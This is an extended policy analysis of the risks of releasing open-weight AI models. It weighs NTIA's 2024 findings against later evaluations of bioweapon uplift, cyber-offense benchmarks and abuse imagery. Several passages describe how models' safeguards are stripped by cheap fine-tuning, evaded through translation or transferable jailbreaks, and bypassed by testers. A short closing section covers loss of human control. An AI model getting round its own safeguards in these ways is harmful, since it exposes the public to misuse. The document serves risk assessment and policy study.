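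Those safeguards were poor in 2024. CDT cited experiments in which researchers undid GPT-4's safety training with 340 examples, succeeding 95 per cent of the time, and got past its safeguards 79 per cent of the time by translating requests into less common languages. CDT argued that this undermined a supposed difference between open and closed models. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it has the odd consequence that open release looks safer by comparison when closed developers do worse at safety. CDT conceded that closed developers, unlike publishers of open weights, can still step in after an incident.

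A comparison that is accurate on release day can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with improved reasoning. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past the safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. The framework advises developers to retest after any material change, such as a new training method or access to new tools.

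### Who has to supply the proof

If nobody knows how much risk a release would add, the outcome depends on the default. The Abundance Institute (2024) asked NTIA to presume that the benefits of openness outweigh the drawbacks, as it believed the history of software had shown. CDT wanted meaningful evidence of marginal risk before the government made policy, and said the case for a substantial risk had "not yet been adequately made". Alongside its technical argument, it argued on constitutional grounds that governments have traditionally had to identify a specific danger before limiting speech or science.

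The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, thought existing systems were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it wanted to set a precedent that developers publish weights only if they can be confident of causing no significant harm. Google (2024) took a position in between, arguing that the benefits of many open models still significantly outweighed the risks, but that some future models might call for a presumption against release. Google both publishes weights and sells access to closed models, so its commercial interests don't clearly favor either side.

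The definition of marginal risk leaves open who bears the burden of proof. In practice, the test tends to favour release, because a risk that has not been measured is easily mistaken for no risk. NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. But Public Knowledge read the report as favouring release, and praised it for finding that many arguments for restriction lacked concrete evidence.

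Critics of open release reasonably complain that the people best able to measure the risk before release are the developers, who have the model but often have little reason to look for risks. Two years later, the evidence was still thin. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 and proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

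Putting the whole burden of proof on developers would also have drawbacks. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to serious harm, so requiring near certainty could end open release altogether, even for models that add nothing to what a search engine offers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, but grants that a frontier model's risks may be unfamiliar and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it.

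A burden of proof that rises with a model's relative capability looks more workable than either default. The 2026 framework proposes the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed models, and less for those that lag behind them. A developer whose model only matches several others could publish after a fairly simple comparison. The first developer to publish a new capability would have no comparable model to point to, so it would have to show what that capability allows people to do.

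## Release that cannot be undone, and the time it leaves to act

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot switch the model off if it turns out to be dangerous, as a company selling access to a closed model can. It therefore has to settle its doubts about safety before the release. Commenters who wanted limits on open models emphasized this difference. It also led NTIA to ask how much warning the government would have before a dangerous capability became public.

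### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three factual premises, and NTIA accepted all of them:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Users can remove the safeguards that the developer built into the model. NTIA cited research in which this cost less than $200 for Llama 2-Chat 13B, a Meta chatbot model, and the model performed as well as before. Whoever does it can share the result, so one skilled person can do the work for everybody else.
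3. Nobody can watch how people use the weights. Outsiders may never learn of a modified version unless its maker posts it.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai acknowledged, before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

A case for caution needs a fourth premise, which is that the model can do serious harm or that somebody could teach it to. Most of the disagreement is about this one. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a steady stream of harm. People notice the harm after one month, but it takes 24 months to build defences that stop it. The expected duration of harm is then:

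- If the developer can withdraw the model: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 months
- If the developer cannot: 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 months

Irreversibility makes the expected harm 24 times as large, whether the chance of harm is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. If the model is harmless, the expected harm is zero whether or not the release can be undone. The factor falls to 2 if defences are ready in two months. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that take a long time to defend against, and weak for models that cannot do much damage.

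### Cutting off an attacker

Developers who publish a model's weights lose ways to stop its misuse. OpenAI, for example, acted against state-backed hackers who were using ChatGPT, and said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public. NTIA wrote more cautiously that the closed model had enabled the disruption "in part". It also took the case as a sign that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available.

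NTIA's rejoinder shows that closed weights do not keep attackers away, but it doesn't address OpenAI's point that a closed developer can act once it finds them. The evidence is also one-sided, because no developer could have seen hackers who ran open models on their own machines, and nobody knows how many there were. Those who chose ChatGPT may simply have wanted the best model available. A group that loses its account can switch to a downloaded model, and it loses less by switching as open models improve.

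Hugging Face argued that states do not need open weights, because they would probably prefer to build their own systems. This is plausible for the richest governments, but much less so for criminals and small groups.

A developer's power to refuse requests can also hinder defenders. In 2026 Hugging Face investigated a breach that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios, the safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

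### Adding what the developer left out

Users can also give an open model abilities that its developer never intended. The Johns Hopkins center gave the example of Evo, the biological model that somebody fine-tuned on viral data within a month of its release. According to the comment, as NTIA quoted it, the data described the capsids (the protein shells around the genetic material) of adeno-associated viruses, a class that infects humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision not to give a model dangerous capabilities is "far from final" once the weights are public.

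The example is good evidence of speed but not of harm. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, and researchers use their shells to deliver gene therapies, so whoever adapted Evo may well have had a medical purpose. But Evo's developer had no means of checking. Somebody with worse intentions would still have needed suitable data. Hugging Face saw this as an opportunity, because limiting access to the collections of harmful examples needed for harmful fine-tuning adds a layer of protection that does not depend on the weights.

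### Replies from supporters of open release

Hugging Face argued that platforms can still do a good deal after weights are released, though it did not suggest that anyone could recall them. Platforms can attach warnings, steer users towards safer models, limit downloads to approved people, or take a model down. These steps can drastically reduce availability, which matters if most would-be misusers are not very persistent. They will not stop a determined attacker who already has a copy or knows where to find one, and Hugging Face acknowledged that models on peer-to-peer networks would often need other measures.

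The company also doubted that closed models are as easy to withdraw as they seem. Their developers can delete them, but may be reluctant to do so once a popular commercial product depends on them. Users can easily get around blocks, and blocks can also shut out honest researchers. Hugging Face named three conditions under which open weights can carry more risk than hosted access:

- The misuse requires a kind of fine-tuning that the hosted service does not offer.
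- Software can easily recognise malicious content as malicious.
- The hosted model's safeguards withstand basic attempts to evade them.

These conditions are sensible to consider. A developer gains little from monitoring, for example, if it cannot tell harmful code from legitimate code. But if Hugging Face meant that all three must hold, its standard was too strict. OpenAI found and disrupted state-linked hackers even though people could get past its safeguards, and imperfect bans still make misuse harder than it would be with a downloaded model.

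Civil liberties and digital rights groups mostly challenged the premise about serious harm. Public Knowledge thought the evidence for the marginal risks of open models was weak, and CDT had pointed out that researchers easily got past the safeguards of closed ones. Permanence even helps with the independent scrutiny that EPIC valued, because an outside researcher can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, while the developer of a closed model may have changed or retired it by then.

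The Center for Data Innovation urged officials to learn from past debates over encryption, and predicted that restrictions on open models would be ineffective and costly. The comparison partly supports the other side, since people could copy encryption software freely once it was published, which is a reason to decide before publication. The think tank's conclusion follows only if somebody else will soon publish an equivalent model. This was fairly certain with encryption, which a few good programmers could write from published ideas, but far fewer organisations can afford to train a leading AI model.

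### Safeguards that survive modification

The second premise would fail if developers could build safeguards that users cannot remove. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. NTIA saw more promise in weakening, before release, the model's ability to produce dangerous information, though it wrote in 2024 that understanding of how well the different safeguards worked was limited. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Hugging Face cited StarCoder 2, an open programming model whose developers removed known malware from the data to make it harder to adapt the model for misuse.

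Two years later, in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed the problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. AISI judged that no approach yet guaranteed safety, but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination.

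Some developers had put little effort into safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations or the development of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Nobody needed to modify the weights to defeat these safeguards, so the results are better evidence of how weak existing safeguards were than of how strong safeguards could become.

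Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concedes that no "kill switch" exists once a model has been downloaded, but opposes a ban. Hedlin wants the United States to develop guardrails that users cannot easily remove and better methods for removing dangerous capabilities. Removing hacking capabilities is especially difficult because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it. Removing that skill would therefore make the model less useful to both attackers and programmers. More generally, users may be able to restore capabilities that the developer removed, as Evo illustrates.

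### The policymaking runway

If safeguards may not last and nobody can recall the weights, officials have to act before a dangerous capability reaches open models. NTIA expected officials to have advance warning because they could see new capabilities in closed models first. It defined the "policymaking runway" as the time between leading closed models achieving a new capability and open-weight models achieving it. NTIA's monitoring plan relied on this lag, and the agency recommended that the government keep measuring it.

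NTIA had asked commenters whether anyone could estimate the lag in general, and three of those it quoted gave figures:

- The Center for AI Policy put it at around 18 months, after comparing the benchmark scores of the leading open and closed models.
- Unlearn.AI, a technology company, estimated six months to a year for models comparable to OpenAI's. It expected longer lags in specialised fields that require expert knowledge or unusual data.
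- Stability AI, which publishes image and text models, counted about eight months before Meta's Llama 2 70B rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and about ten before Falcon-180B, from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, surpassed it.

Databricks gave no number but thought that open developers were not far behind and that the gap might be closing.

Meta said that no general estimate of the lag between closed models and comparable open ones was possible, because it depended on too many variables, including developers' business models. EleutherAI said the lag was hard to predict reliably because it depended mainly on funding. Hugging Face did not estimate it either, writing that timelines vary with a model's usefulness and cost, but it said that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one.

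These figures are less precise than they look. To support its claim that the gap was closing, Stability AI cited an older lag of about 28 months between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the open model GPT-J. But OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages during 2019, so people who wanted that capability did not have to wait for GPT-J. A list of successful catch-ups also understates the lag because it leaves out whatever open models have not yet matched.

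Forecasts of the lag also differed. Withers (2024), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy could lengthen it. Hugging Face saw cost as less of an obstacle because Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive model for $10 million.

### What later measurements found

Researchers have since measured the lag more systematically. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and has a separate index for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, draws on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private, meaning that the test questions are not public. The main estimates are:

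| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 10 months |
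| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

All of these figures are well below the Center for AI Policy's 18 months. The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason not to rely on the lowest figures, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so the last two rows do not show that the gap widened between July and October.

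AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 fairly short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. Open models seem to trail closed ones by less on separate skills than on long operations, although AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

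The lag can even disappear for a particular skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the company's results for GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest closed models. On CyberGym, which tests finding vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, which tests building working exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. An official who looked only at CyberGym would have concluded that there was no time left to act, even though Mythos 5 still had a clear lead on ExploitBench.

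Some open models may have no closed predecessor. NTIA described Evo, for example, as a state-of-the-art tool for biological design, so officials who waited for a closed model to show such a capability first might have had no warning.

The difference in ability between open and closed models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks the best closed models can complete become 1.8 times as long over a four-month lag and 2.8 times as long over a seven-month lag. Open models therefore always remain behind, but they can do much more each time they reach the level closed models had earlier.

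### How much an agency could do in 131 days

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI, like AISI on its short tasks, found the two comparable in cyber capability. For hacking ability at that level, the runway lasted 131 days. Suppose a US agency had suspected on the first day that this ability was too dangerous to publish. A brisk schedule might have looked like this:

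| Date in 2026 | Stage | Days used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | The agency starts testing Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| 7 March | Testing ends, and officials start drafting a proposal | 30 |
| 6 April | The agency publishes the proposal for comment | 60 |
| 6 May | The comment period closes | 90 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 131 |

The agency would have had 41 days to read the comments, make a decision and put it into effect. The 30 days for testing and the 30 for drafting are assumptions, but the comment period is as long as the one NTIA allowed in 2024.

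NTIA took 125 days to get from its comment deadline to its report. At that pace, the agency would have finished on 8 September, 84 days after the release. AISI's network test leaves more time, 204 days from the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, but an agency that had started then would still have been 11 days late. The whole process took 274 days, from the executive order of 30 October 2023, which NTIA cited in its request for comment, to the report of 30 July 2024, and it produced advice rather than a restriction. The Center for AI Policy had estimated 18 months, which would have given an agency that began in February 2026 until August 2027.

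The schedule is optimistic in assuming that officials recognised the danger at once and had both the staff to act on it and the legal power to stop a release. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Its legal power to stop a release by a Chinese developer such as Z.ai would also have been doubtful.

Officials might, however, be able to start earlier. NTIA measured the time available to act from the moment a closed model achieves a capability, but the published estimates start at the model's release, and developers have their models for some time before that. An agency that tested a closed model a month before release would have an extra month to act. It could also save time by consulting the public in advance on what it would do if a model passed a given test.

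The lag is useful even to a government that cannot stop the release. AISI sees it mainly as time for defenders to strengthen their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. Sometimes a developer also announces a model shortly before releasing its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but, eWeek reports, held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety evaluations and security work. That might be enough time to test a model through the developer's own service and alert defenders, but it is too short for even a 30-day consultation.

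## Evidence on weapons, cyberattacks and abuse imagery

How much warning officials need depends on what a model lets people do, and in 2024 the evidence on that was uneven. NTIA could cite a controlled experiment for biological weapons, small studies and news reports for cyberattacks, and evidence of harm already occurring for sexual abuse imagery.

### Biological and other weapons

NTIA thought open weights might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon because the weights are easy to obtain, adapt and share. It worried about language models mainly because they might pass on existing knowledge. Biological design tools such as Evo, the subject of the Johns Hopkins comment, can produce new information, such as a DNA sequence that does not occur in nature.

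NTIA nevertheless concluded that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift", or extra help, beyond what a person could manage with information on the internet. This conclusion was firmer than its evidence allowed. The endnote to the claim cites no experiment and names a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. NTIA also wrote that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can find through closed models and search engines.

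The main experiment behind this part of the report came from RAND. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked researchers to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. Twelve teams of three worked on four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

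Four biologists and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), the biologists for biological feasibility and the security experts for operational feasibility. The study combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a plan needed both. One team, for example, scored 4.50 on operations but only 1.25 on biology:

√(4.50 × 1.25) ≈ 2.37

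An ordinary average would have given that plan 2.88. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios to test how much the members' background mattered. The average scores were:

| Teams | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Extra teams with a model but little knowledge of biology or AI | 2 | 1.69 |
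| Extra team with a model and skill at evading safeguards | 1 | 5.24 |

Among the twelve main teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. The team skilled at evading safeguards scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to careful reading of published research, not to the model. That team also finished late and missed the experts' group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average; a half-point reduction would have put it second.

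Twelve teams are too few to rule out that a model gives useful help. The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of using a model, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The experiment also covered only planning, not laboratory work.

The RAND study is also weak evidence about open weights in particular. RAND did not name its two models, which dated from the summer of 2023. Model A refused many detailed questions, so some of its users went back to Google. Someone with an open model could have removed the refusals, but it is doubtful that this would have helped. Model B answered more freely, and its teams did slightly worse, partly because they had to check its answers.

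OpenAI ran a similar study on GPT-4, a closed model, in which participants worked alone to find the information needed for a given scenario. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes its conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Walsh points out that this experiment also measured access to information, not the ability to make a weapon.

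### A trial in a real laboratory

Two years later, researchers had better evidence about practical laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

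The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, from the same class as in the Evo example, and it carried only a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants with the models did no better:

- Internet only: 5 of 76 completed all three tasks (6.6 per cent)
- Internet and models: 4 of 77 completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent)

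The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were worse at DNA assembly, where they often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

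So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting this. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in a further analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with a small benefit, no benefit or a slight disadvantage, but it makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely.

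Specialists and experienced forecasters had badly misjudged the difficulty of the trial, predicting that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group would finish. NTIA had warned in 2024 that information might not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, since people also need skill, equipment and materials. The results support that warning, even though the organisers supplied the equipment and materials.

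All the models in the trial were closed, but they ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights. Open models generally lagged behind these closed ones, so the results are a rough upper limit on how much general-purpose open models of mid-2025 would have helped similar novices. The limit does not apply to models adapted to biology, to later models, or to trained biologists. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with experts, who could use a model's advice better and would notice more of its mistakes.

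### What developers say about their own models

Developers now classify their models by how much they might help with weapons. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a study of how models handle dangerous biological requests, Anthropic found evidence that its closed model Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach a higher threshold, which covers help for experts and new kinds of weapon.

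"Could plausibly" is a precautionary standard that a company may adopt because it cannot rule the danger out, so this does not prove that Opus 4.8 would enable an attack. But the wording is hard to reconcile with applying NTIA's flat statement to the models of 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, rates the Beam model's effect on biological and chemical weapons as "Limited", and states that outside evaluations supported its ratings where they applied. In some of its biological tests, the model answers questions in one turn without tools. Hong and colleagues found that high scores on knowledge tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory, while testing without tools can understate what a skilled user could get from it.

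There is much less evidence on open-weight language models. GPT-4, the models in the laboratory trial and Opus 4.8 were all closed, and RAND did not name the models it used. The case for concern about open language models is therefore mostly inferred from two well-supported claims: they tend to reach the level of closed models within months, and users can remove their safeguards. Direct tests would be better evidence. For open biological design tools, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving dangerous data out of training slows misuse but does not prevent it.

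According to RAND's figures, only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years used a biological weapon, about one in 5,800, and the median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero. This is reassuring only if the reasons such attacks are rare persist. Better models could make them more common if attackers mostly lacked knowledge, but would matter less if attackers lacked laboratory skill or did not want to use such weapons.

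### Harms the user wants and harms nobody wants

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gave NTIA a useful way to sort the risks, based on whether the "deployer", the person or organisation that runs the model, intends the harm. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, by CISA officials Cable and Black, explains the idea. Some harms are intended, such as breaking into a network or making intimate images of someone without consent. Others are harms the deployer does not intend, as when an electricity company installs a model with a security flaw.

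An electricity company wants its safeguards to work and has no reason to remove them. A developer can make its model resistant to common flaws, and outsiders can inspect it. But an attacker who runs the model will try to get around any protection. Cable and Black expected many such attempts to succeed, so they thought writing software with fewer vulnerabilities was the better defence against AI-assisted hacking.

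They also argued that the accidental harms deserved as much attention as deliberate abuse, which had dominated the debate. In their view, published weights are not enough for a full inspection, because without the training data users have only a limited ability to understand or fix a model's weaknesses.

NTIA adopted the distinction and agreed that developers could prevent accidental harms more easily. It also quoted CISA's view that an open model from a responsible developer will probably be less prone to harm and abuse than one that outsiders cannot audit. This is convincing for accidental harms but much less so for misuse, since an audit does not stop a criminal from misusing a sound model on a private computer.

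Cable and Black also drew on the history of security tools that both attackers and defenders use. They described a general consensus among security professionals that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would obtain them anyway. The comparison was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models need less help from their users. Traditional hacking tools require someone who knows how to attack a network, whereas a model that can plan and carry out the attack supplies some of that skill.

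### NTIA's evidence on cyberattacks

NTIA's evidence that attackers were using open models was thin. It relied on a news story about the security company CrowdStrike's findings on criminals' use of Llama 2. The report's main text says that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details, while an endnote states as fact that it helped them design tools for doing so. NTIA also cited research in which models broke into websites without human guidance, but it described those models as closed.

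Other evidence suggested the effect would be modest. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in January 2024 that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would depend on human expertise in the near term, so any limited benefit would go mainly to attackers who were already capable. NTIA noted that free hacking tools such as Metasploit had been available for years and hackers might not bother to change methods that worked. Open models also helped defenders, who could use them to detect threats without sending confidential data to another company.

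NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk of open weights "remains unclear" and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. This was a fair conclusion given what was known, and more careful than the statement on weapons, even though the evidence on weapons was not much stronger.

NTIA also considered attacks on other AI models. Researchers had found that a technique for getting around Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, which were closed. An attacker can therefore practise unobserved on an open model, then use what works against a closed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists this as a possible risk. Publishing one company's weights can thus make another company's closed model less secure, and comparing the two models' abilities would not reveal this effect.

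### What open models can do to a network

By 2026, government testers were measuring cyber capabilities directly. In an early evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

Eight months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did considerably better than the best earlier open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task. One kind comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real, recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open model of the previous month, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never reached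 the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

The other test was the simulated company network with a 32-step attack that AISI had used on earlier models. The average progress was:

- GLM-5.2: step 11
- Kimi K3: step 17
- The most capable US models: step 28.5

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than most real targets because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure there was a route through.

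One success in ten attempts is too little data to give a precise rate, but even an unreliable model may be useful to someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are also much cheaper to run than closed ones. On a real network, however, the first failures might alert the defenders.

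Officials who judge a model by its overall ranking may underestimate its hacking ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models in general, but AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a closed model that was six months older, but its cyber results matched one that was only four months older. These comparisons use different tests, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

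These scores measure capability, not the harm that open release adds. The testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards to see everything the models could do. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards and might lose the account. The relevant comparison is therefore between an open model with no effective safeguards and a stronger closed model that sometimes refuses, which the tests did not make.

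AISI regards the growing abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The size of that risk is uncertain because nobody has a reliable count of attacks that used open models.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The child protection nonprofit Thorn told NTIA that people were already using openly shared models to make sexual abuse imagery of children. Offenders could turn an innocent photograph of a child into sexual material and use it for extortion. Children were also using such images to bully one another.

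In a separate comment to NIST, Thorn and All Tech Is Human (ATIH), another nonprofit, warned that generated images make it harder to identify victims. The police have to work out whether a picture shows a real child who needs help. Realistic fakes can take investigators' time away from real cases, and so can harm children who do not appear in the imagery.

Much of the research behind these concerns came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse. In June 2023, David Thiel of the observatory and Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn examined how generative models had changed abuse imagery. NTIA drew on their work for the finding that artificial abuse imagery had mostly been unrealistic, for example in the style of anime, until open image models made it realistic enough to pass for photographs. Since two of the researchers worked for Thorn, their study and Thorn's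 comment are not independent evidence. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse imagery from the internet, also reported realistic images in 2023.

Thiel published another study in December 2023, which found known abuse images in the data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. This pointed to a cause that developers could address. Cable and Black likewise suggested filtering the training data of widely distributed models so that they do not learn to make intimate imagery. As with other safeguards, users may be able to undo the effect of filtering by fine-tuning the model.

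Abuse imagery was the best documented of the three harms because the model's output is itself the harm. By contrast, a plan for a biological weapon hurts nobody until someone makes and uses the weapon, and an exploit has to reach a vulnerable computer. Abuse images can also leave evidence, because people share them and platforms report them, so researchers did not have to simulate a criminal or estimate what a future model might do.

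There were nevertheless few confirmed cases. According to *Generative AI*, a report by the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, 4,700 of about 36 million reports of online child exploitation in the United States in 2023 involved verified AI-generated material, or roughly one in 7,700. The real share was probably higher, since a platform may not recognise a realistic image as artificial. Even so, the figure suggests that NTIA's warning about a flood of material that would overwhelm the authorities was more a forecast than a description of 2023.

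NTIA based its finding that open models had increased the marginal risk of abuse imagery mainly on how much of it they let people produce, and how quickly. The models responsible were too small to meet the executive order's definition. A large language model needs many weights to store facts and handle long chains of reasoning. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion needs fewer, sometimes under a billion, because it only turns a short description into a picture and does most of its computation on a compressed version of the image. The order used parameter count as a rough measure of general ability, but producing abuse imagery does not require much general ability. The order's examples of dangerous tasks did not include abuse imagery either.

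Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material is unusually difficult. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, US law offers no federal protection to companies or researchers who run such tests, and a successful test may itself produce an illegal image. Thorn suggests an indirect method, in which testers assume that a model that can depict both children and nude adults can combine the two. This cautious rule would count some models as dangerous even though they have other effective safeguards, but testers can apply it without breaking the law.

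By 2025, a handful of open-weight video models had become the main tools for making realistic intimate videos of people without their consent, much as a few image models had earlier for still images.

NTIA was less certain about political deepfakes, which rely on similar technology. The best-known American example it cited, a fake recording of President Biden that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire, came from a closed voice-cloning model. In India, campaigners used open models to send voters personalised videos, but some reports after the election said the technology had not caused the feared confusion and had helped politicians reach people in more languages. NTIA thought current open models might not make political deepfakes substantially worse, since people could already make them with closed models. Political deepfakes also have to reach and persuade voters to affect an election,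 whereas intimate deepfakes harm the people they depict even if few others see them.

### Loss of human control

The executive order's definition also included the evasion of human control. NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative" and set it aside in an endnote, mainly because AI agents (models that take actions on a computer) could not complete complex or open-ended tasks on their own. It quoted an assessment from Georgetown's CSET that agents did well in the game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for practical use, and that researchers were often working on narrower tasks such as booking flights.

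According to the same endnote, open weights might matter if agents improved, because users could remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer had intended. In its conclusions, NTIA did not follow up on either point or ask commenters for evidence about them.

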